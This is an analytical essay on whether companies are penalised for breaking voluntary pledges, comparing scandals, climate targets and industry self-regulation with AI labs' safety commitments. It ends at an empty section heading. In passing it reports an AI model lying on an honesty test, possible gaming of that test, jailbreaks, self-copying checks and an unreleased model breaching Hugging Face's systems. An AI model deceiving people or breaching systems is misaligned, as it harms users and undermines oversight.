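If people forget a scandal much faster than they forgive it, repeating the story can bring back part of the penalty. A model by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues offers one reason the public would listen. In the model, a topic loses popularity because people have seen too much of it, but the effect of old material wears off, so after a long enough break the topic can grow again almost as if it were new. Anniversaries also help, since Wikipedia views of past events rise again around the first one.

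Suppose, with invented numbers, that news of a broken pledge initially costs a company *L* a year, and that this loss halves every two months. The company loses 0.24*L* in total. If a rival or a journalist then revives the story once a year for five years, each reminder starts a new loss that also halves every two months. If the starting size of these losses shrinks with the 19-year half-life from the survey experiment, the total rises to about 1.3*L*. A single penalty that also started at *L* a year would cost the company the same if its half-life were 11 months.

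Reminders seem to have less effect than this in real campaigns. Challengers in House races have good reason to bring up scandals from early in the term, yet Pereira and Waterbury found no significant loss from most scandals that old. Voters may discount accusations that come from an opponent, or old stories may attract little attention. In *Throwing the bum out*, Praino advises challengers to act quickly.

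Anger over a broken pledge could also fade faster if people often think or talk about it. Psychologists have found that unpleasant feelings about past events usually fade faster than pleasant ones, and PsyPost's *The fading affect bias impacts most memories* reports that this difference was larger for people who often thought or talked about the event. But feelings about political events faded less than feelings about everyday ones, so a broken safety pledge might stay painful for longer if people see it as political.

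AI companies also have less reason than political challengers to keep reminding the public of a rival's scandal, because a company that attacks another over a broken pledge invites questions about its own pledges. Campaigners, journalists and former employees seem more likely to remind the public.

### How far companies resemble politicians

House elections are two years apart, so their results can't show a penalty that disappears within a few months. Chatbot subscribers can switch at any time, so they can punish a company while they are still angry, but they may return before a voter would have had a chance to vote.

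Party loyalty probably shortens political penalties. A voter who dislikes her representative's conduct may still prefer him to the other party's candidate, while a chatbot user can often find a close substitute. *Do Scandals Matter?* (Rottinghaus 2023) examined presidential, gubernatorial and congressional scandals from 1972 to 2021 and found that their consequences differed between periods and institutions. A half-life estimated from House elections in the 1980s may therefore not hold even for Congress today.

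Elections have one advantage as a means of punishment, because people can vote against a politician they never supported, while people who are not customers of an AI company have no such vote. Praino and colleagues think some of the lost margin came from people who had not voted before and turned out to remove the member, although turnout rose by only 1.6% and the rise was not statistically significant.

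Voters can press their representatives to act. But if public interest in a broken pledge fades like interest in events on Wikipedia, most readers will have stopped paying attention within two weeks, long before a legislature could draft a bill and vote on it.

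## What happened when companies missed pledges in other industries

Most research on scandals starts with the ones that made the news, so it leaves out broken pledges the public never heard about. Company climate targets avoid this problem because researchers can list the targets first and then check what became of each one. They are also the closest parallel to an AI safety pledge. A company writes its own target, usually without any law requiring it, and most of the people the target protects are not its customers. If anything, a climate target should be easier to enforce than an AI pledge, because it has a number and a date.

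### How the 2020 climate targets ended

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, used CDP's yearly survey, the largest source of companies' climate disclosures. They found 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020 and kept only substantial targets, which ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together the companies directly produced about 5% of the world's emissions.

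| What happened to the target | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Appeared in the news for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept answering the survey but stopped mentioning the target before anyone could learn the result. Finnair is an example. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

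Some of the 320 companies had probably replaced an old target with a stricter one. But where a target covered total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from the company's own figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed their targets. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies known to have missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. Sixteen used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result to see the miss.

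### No visible penalty

Investors could learn of a missed target from CDP's survey results, released on 11 October 2021, from the company's sustainability report, or from a newspaper article. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices over the three days around the publication of any of these. They also found no significant difference between companies that missed their targets and companies that met them in the tone of environmental news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders.

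The share price result can't rule out a small penalty. With company-specific moves of 2% a day, the average move of 88 shares over three days has a standard error of nearly 0.4 percentage points, so a fall of half a percent, or $200 million for a company worth $40 billion, could easily go undetected. But trading volume did not rise significantly either, which suggests that few investors learned anything they thought worth acting on. The data also stop in 2021, so they would miss a penalty that took years to arrive.

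*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that after companies set targets, a measure of long-term environmental news sentiment rose by 1.3% and their environmental scores from two rating agencies rose by 2.1% and 3.9%. These gains were small, but the companies that later missed their targets did not significantly lose them. Share prices did not react to the announcements, so the "free lunch", as the researchers call it, consisted of better press and ratings.

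Press coverage was less lopsided than this suggests, because newspapers ignored most of the targets from beginning to end. Of the 1,041 companies, 89 (9%) made the news when they set their targets. About 8% of those that met their targets made the news for doing so, compared with 3% of those that missed them. The researchers searched headlines for words such as "fail", "miss" and "behind", so they could have overlooked a headline about a company that "scrapped" its target.

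AI companies made their best-known pledges at the White House and at an international summit, and outside groups now score the companies on whether they comply. The chance that somebody notices a broken AI pledge is therefore probably well above 3%. However, an inadequate safety test is much harder to identify than a missed 24% cut.

### Other reasons for the silence

Perhaps people knew about the missed targets and had good reasons to let them go. Jiang and colleagues tested four such reasons.

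The pandemic might have seemed a fair excuse for missing a pledge, so the researchers dropped the industries whose revenue changed most between 2019 and 2020. They still found no penalty.

Companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to miss them, and the researchers found almost no penalty for missing even an easy target, so forgiveness for aiming too high doesn't seem to explain the lack of penalties. The exception was the rating agency MSCI, which gave companies that missed unambitious targets an environmental score about 5% lower than companies that met theirs. MSCI told the researchers that it considers past results, so it seems to have kept track of whether companies met their targets.

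A third possibility is that investors had seen the failures coming. A company that promised a 20% cut between 2015 and 2020 should have managed about 16% by 2019 at a steady pace. But share prices did not react significantly when the 2018 and 2019 surveys showed that companies were behind. Finally, the researchers found no penalty even in high-emitting industries, where emissions probably matter more than they do to, say, an insurer.

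The tests for the pandemic, ambition and high-emitting industries are weaker than the main one because each uses only some of the companies. All four tests also leave open the possibility that investors never cared about the targets. Share prices did not rise when companies made the promises, so investors had no gain to take back. If investors didn't care, rather than just not noticing the missed targets, more publicity alone wouldn't fix the problem.

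### The three companies that made the news

The news covered the missed targets of only three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. Headlines said that FedEx and Kraft Heinz had missed their goals, and their shares had abnormal returns of −4.2% and −5.8%, respectively, from the day before the article to ten days after it. Gildan's headline did not mention a failure, and its abnormal return was −0.3%. The following year, FedEx and Kraft Heinz received shareholder proposals on environmental issues.

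All three companies had acknowledged the miss in their own sustainability reports. None of the 62 companies without a known admission made the news for missing a target, and neither did any of the 320 whose targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public punishes companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

If a bad headline really does cost a company 5% of its value, a company worth $40 billion loses $2 billion. Three of the 26 companies that admitted a miss got news coverage, so the expected cost of admitting one is about $230 million. On this evidence, a company that says nothing loses nothing. The same problem arises in Pei's model of erasable records, where deleting a lapse is easier than avoiding it. Here, anyone with several years of CDP surveys could have spotted the deletion, but newspapers apparently did not look.

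The 5% figure is doubtful, though. With the same daily moves of 2%, a single share typically drifts by about 7% over twelve trading days, which is more than either company lost. Kraft Heinz also had other news at the time. Kraft Heinz (2020) published its sustainability report on 16 September, the day after it presented a new strategy to investors. It also announced the sale of a cheese business for $3.2 billion on 15 September, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kraft Heinz will cut $2 billion in costs* (2020).

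The sizes of the two falls don't match the sizes of the two failures very well either. Kraft Heinz had promised to cut greenhouse gases, energy, water and waste by 15% per ton of product. Querolo (2020) reported for Bloomberg that its greenhouse gas emissions had instead risen by 8% by 2019. FedEx came much closer to its target. Supply Chain Dive reports that it had aimed to cut aircraft emissions by 30% from their 2005 level, and FedEx's *2022 ESG Executive Summary* (2022) reports a 27% cut, measured against the cargo capacity it flew. If investors were punishing broken promises, they hardly distinguished between FedEx's near miss and Kraft Heinz's rise in emissions.

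The shareholder proposals are also only loosely connected to the targets. One asked Kraft Heinz to report on its plans for a low-carbon economy, and the other asked FedEx to report on its climate lobbying. Jiang and colleagues say that three cases are too few to draw conclusions from. The finding that newspapers covered only companies that had admitted failure seems fairly solid, but it is a guess that this coverage hurt them.

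Some broader evidence suggests that journalists influence whether companies meet their targets. In countries with a freer press, smaller shares of companies missed or dropped their targets. Companies that received more coverage of their emissions from 2017 to 2019 were also more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. Deterrence might explain both patterns, but countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, and companies that are doing well have more reason to seek publicity.

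Fewer companies met their targets in countries that require environmental disclosure, mainly because more of them dropped the targets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Another possibility is that companies elsewhere exaggerated their success.

### A whole industry's pledge

In the American chemical industry, one company's failures embarrassed its competitors, which does not usually happen when a company breaks a climate target. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

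The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own environmental targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI companies set their own danger thresholds. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the rules, but had never done so.

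King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of a similar size in the same line of business.

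Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler version of the analysis they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, because this difference was no longer significant once they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. Members had started out dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and a member could easily have cited that fall as proof that Responsible Care was working.

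King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen". If a careless company can join as easily as a careful one, the public can't use membership to tell them apart, and the careless company escapes some of the pressure to improve. In reputation models, it can pass for a commitment type by paying a membership fee. Their data also allow a more innocent explanation for part of the result. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier than companies that reported less carefully.

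The industry later gave the programme new leaders, outside inspections and a system for disciplining members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King thought these changes had helped, because members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also reported evidence that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears.

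Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that outside certification, which became compulsory for members in 2005, had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures rather than results, so an inspector could approve a company's paperwork however much it polluted. Anthropic's outside reviewers have a similar remit.

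### Why nuclear power did better

American nuclear power companies set up their own voluntary safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and it seems to have worked. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The institute had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute showed the commission its private assessment of a member, which the commission could then inspect itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A power company that ignored its peers therefore risked losing all its income, even if the public never heard about it.

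The scheme had two other advantages. It involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a cheaper rival. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete fiercely. King and Lenox treat the lesson about sanctions as a hypothesis because it comes from comparing two programmes that differed in several ways.

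Some voluntary schemes work without the threat of regulation, but usually because the members are protecting their own interests. King's example is a fishery at Port Lincoln in Australia, where fishermen agreed to catch fewer lobsters. The lobsters they left behind laid more eggs, and the fishermen made more money for less work. In contrast, when a chemical company cuts its emissions or an AI company delays a dangerous model, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

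### Climate targets since 2020

Climate targets remain popular despite the lack of any obvious penalty for missing them. Tonello's *Emission Impossible* cites figures from The Conference Board, a business research group, showing that 84% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Many of these companies may also miss their targets. Of those with targets for their direct emissions, 58% reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. They could still meet their targets, since a company can make late progress or have years left. But only 24% of the sustainability executives The Conference Board polled were confident about most of their targets, and 55% named cost or competing uses of money as a likely reason to change or delay one.

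Companies whose targets ended in 2025 have now had to decide whether to report the result. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers on the 2020 study, was asked what a repeat of it would find. "I hope the results would be different," she said in Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets*. There was some reason for hope, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2024 requiring large companies to report progress towards their targets, but by 2026 there were efforts to rescind it.

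Some of the companies struggling to meet their climate targets have also made AI safety pledges. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025 as it expanded its AI business, and Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34%. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) examined the climate strategies of 20 large companies in depth, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and rated none of the 20 as having "reasonable" integrity or better. If these companies drop their climate targets to build more AI, it will become clearer whether their customers and investors object.

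## Which AI safety pledges have been broken

Unlike climate targets, most AI safety pledges contain no number or date, so anyone checking one must first decide what would count as keeping it. Researchers have tried several times to score compliance across the industry. Their scores are useful but easy to misread as the share of promises that companies kept.

### What the audits measured

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They scored all 16 signatories on each question, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained good enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately.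 They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

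These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges a company to publish anything. A company scores zero if it guards its model weights carefully but says nothing about it, even though publishing the details might help a thief.

Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for the pledge to label AI-generated audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. So an average of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A zero on public reporting comes closest to showing a broken pledge, because not publishing is itself the failure. Despite its high score, OpenAI got zeros on reporting its flagship model's limitations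 and suitable uses.

Journalists had encountered the loose wording earlier, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed. Google, Microsoft and Meta did pay outsiders to report flaws, as promised, but excluded important ones such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought such programmes arguably complied. He was more critical of OpenAI, whose programme excluded all problems with its models. He also pointed out that Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying.

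The companies' own safety frameworks are no easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the demanding criteria only partly explain the low scores.

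Unlike Wang and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues graded the promises themselves. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. They concluded that with such wording, outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept its commitments. No company scored above 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Some commitments had also weakened over time, and without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

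The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, which its reviewers called "moving goalposts". For the index, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

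The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it says it publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the grading penalises companies that publish their models for customers to adapt, since those customers can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to discount the grades, but readers can check the claim about the four companies by comparing old and new versions of their frameworks.

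### Pledges that companies missed

A company misses a pledge when it fails to do what it promised while the pledge is still in force. It reinterprets a pledge when it says the wording never covered the case at hand, and it rewrites a pledge when it publishes new wording. Outsiders can usually recognise a miss once they look. A reinterpretation tends to lead to a dispute over what the wording means, and a rewrite may remove the commitment that the company would otherwise have missed.

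In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

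OpenAI first said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That summer, it wrote to US senators who had asked about the pledge, saying the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company. The original announcement had tied the compute to the much narrower goal of keeping superintelligent AI under control. Filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could count towards the 20% under the later description but hardly under the original one.

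The Superalignment pledge also shows that a numerical pledge is hard to check when only the company can see the accounts. Outsiders did not know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, or whether it would provide the promised share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. OpenAI could say that it had until 2027, but it closed the team that was supposed to use the compute, which seems close enough to withdrawing the pledge early.

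Google had a smaller lapse when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without the safety report that its White House pledge required. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the release, it published a short report, which critics found thin, and later a fuller one.

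The three-week delay mattered because members of the public were already using the model, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start. The pledge has no deadline if a company can also decide when a release stops being experimental.

xAI missed a deadline that did have a date. The safety framework it had promised at Seoul was due by the French summit in February 2025. It published a draft that month, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The more complete version came in August 2025, six months late. This is the AI pledge most like a climate target, and nobody needed to interpret anything to see that xAI had missed it.

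### Pledges that companies reinterpreted

xAI's finished framework contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe when somebody puts it under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher thinks the exception runs the wrong way, because a coding model often acts on its own, and the limit was there to catch models that might escape their users' control.

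The next model she describes, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. The rule may have pushed xAI to make the model more honest, or the company may have trained or tested the model until it just passed. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

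OpenAI defended itself by calling its own framework "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous. If the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure, the company can always say it has no proof that they are required.

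The same month, Google shipped an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Asked whether it had published any, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied. It later added that its further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

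A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher thinks this suggests Deep Think had already been running on an unannounced new model. If she is right, Google's first answer was misleading, but outsiders can judge only from the timing and the jump in scores. If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept the part of its promise that affects safety while neglecting the part that lets others check.

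Gallagher's article comes from a group that exists to catch companies doing wrong, and she presents each case in its worst light. Every company had a reply, and no independent body decided before release who was right in any of these cases. A vague rule leaves a company an innocent explanation, as bad luck does for a seller in models where the signs of effort are noisy.

### Pledges that companies rewrote

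When OpenAI dropped its "medium" risk limit in April 2025, it also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* also reports that OpenAI said it would make any change cautiously. According to Fortune, safety experts were divided over the changes, and several commended the company.

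A clause like this makes a company's promise depend on the behaviour of its least careful rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards could fall across the industry. Each company could truthfully say that it had added only a little to the existing risk.

OpenAI's remaining rules still had some effect. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A narrow reading of the framework might not have required this. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles.

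However, OpenAI was by then also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes in OpenAI's safety practices to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Revising the rules after such a failure seems reasonable, but the revision came just as the strictest part of the old rules had begun to apply.

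Anthropic had loosened its policy in smaller steps before the large one. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the stricter protection it had planned for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the danger came mainly from users who bypassed the model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic weakened the standard just before it first had to meet it, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

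The best-known pledge was Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which most readers took to mean that it would pause if it had to. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

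In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. It argued that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards, which it promises to keep whatever happens, and will add stronger ones if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful too. For the second condition to apply, Anthropic must have strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. It would then match them, delaying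 its own models if necessary. Given the grades outside experts give AI companies, one careless company would probably be enough to release Anthropic from this commitment.

### Honest updating or an empty pledge

Anthropic has a good defence of its decision to rewrite the policy openly. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three choices the company had. It could keep the pause pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third choice, though they disliked the new policy at first.

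The old pledge may also have distorted Anthropic's judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding otherwise could trigger a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he does not believe the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. Even an unbroken pledge can do harm if it makes testers hope for a particular answer, and the outsiders who rely on the test results would be the least likely to notice.

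In return, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that cover some models it uses only internally. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company grades itself on them in public and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. In effect, it has replaced one large promise with several smaller ones that people can check.

The case against voluntary pledges is that companies will drop them when they become inconvenient. That is the only time a pledge matters, because a company needs no pledge to do what suits it. Two governance researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's in this way, because investors who fund billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate rules that get in the way of returns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped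 devise such policies, had already written in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

The pause pledge also served as a public warning. If a company had stopped training, or openly broken its promise to stop, the news would have made front pages and might have moved a government to act. Williams and Freund concede that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger while justifying a release will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will retreat from their pledges without publishing such reports.

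The new wording also makes the policy harder to break. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but acknowledges that companies may differ widely over what counts as one. Its board can approve the next change after consulting the trust that helps govern the company, and no outsider has a vote. The change log became less informative too. In it, Anthropic describes the 2024 revision item by item over more than a page, but for February 2026 it says only that the policy is a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post.

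Whether the rewrite removed a real safeguard depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund had always doubted that it would, which is partly why the rewrite troubled them less than it did other critics. If they were right, the rewrite made the world no more dangerous and only corrected a false impression. But the company would then have enjoyed two and a half years of credit for a promise it was unlikely to keep, and Williams and Freund themselves say that it failed to correct people who took the pledge as binding.

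Publicly rewriting a pledge seems clearly better than quietly missing it, and better than reinterpreting it, as companies did when they claimed to be keeping rules that most readers thought they had broken. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, outsiders at least learned what they could no longer count on. That is a reason to trust Anthropic's statements about its own policy, but not much of a reason to rely on its next pledge if keeping it would mean falling behind competitors.

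### Which criticism brought a correction

Outsiders criticised all of these decisions, and in a few cases the company then did part of what it had promised.

| Pledge | How the company fell short | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for Superalignment (2023) | Missed, then reinterpreted | It told senators that the pledge covered all its safety work |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Missed | It published a short report after three weeks and a fuller one later |
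| xAI: safety framework by February 2025 | Missed | It published a fuller version in August 2025 |
| OpenAI: no release above "medium" risk (rewritten April 2025) | Rewrote | It began another rewrite in 2026 |
| xAI: limit on lying (August 2025) | Reinterpreted | A later model scored just under the limit |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Reinterpreted | It called its own wording ambiguous |
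| Google: evaluations for Deep Think (February 2026) | Reinterpreted | It said it had done more tests, and published a report with its next model |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards (dropped February 2026) | Rewrote | It kept a conditional promise to delay |

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest late correction and xAI's framework is the other, but no one can show that criticism caused either. Google had already said that it would publish a report, though complaints may have brought it forward. xAI published its framework shortly after signing the safety chapter of a European code of practice that requires one. The Future of Life Institute also noticed companies publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so regulation, rather than criticism, may explain some of the improvement.

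Both corrections also required little effort. Google and xAI had to publish documents, which took some staff time and perhaps caused some embarrassment. Critics who asked for more demanding changes have so far had less success. OpenAI did not revive the Superalignment team. The institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing, but the version of the policy in force since July 2026 still makes any delay conditional.

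Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that five of the nine had filled it in, though hardly any had shown interest at first. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and the three companies that failed are all among them.

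## What broken AI pledges have cost the companies

None of the eight lapses set off a large customer boycott. Whether they hurt the companies in other ways depends on the audience, since customers, staff, investors and governments can each withhold something different. The sharpest measured reaction came from customers, who were angry about a military contract rather than a missed safety pledge.

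### The ChatGPT boycott

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about how the military could use Claude. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to label the company a national security risk and end its contract. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal worth up to $200 million to supply the Pentagon instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the limits Anthropic had wanted.

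Many ChatGPT users thought OpenAI had taken advantage of a rival's principles, and they urged each other to cancel. Some were already upset about a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*).

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

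The number of people who left was much smaller than these percentages suggest. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their usual rate, so the excess over those four days equalled eight normal days of uninstalls. Daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, because the total was only 2% lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so even a small share of ChatGPT's users switching to Claude could increase Claude's audience by a large percentage.

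OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract, but within days Altman said the company would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. He also wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

### What happened to ChatGPT's users afterwards

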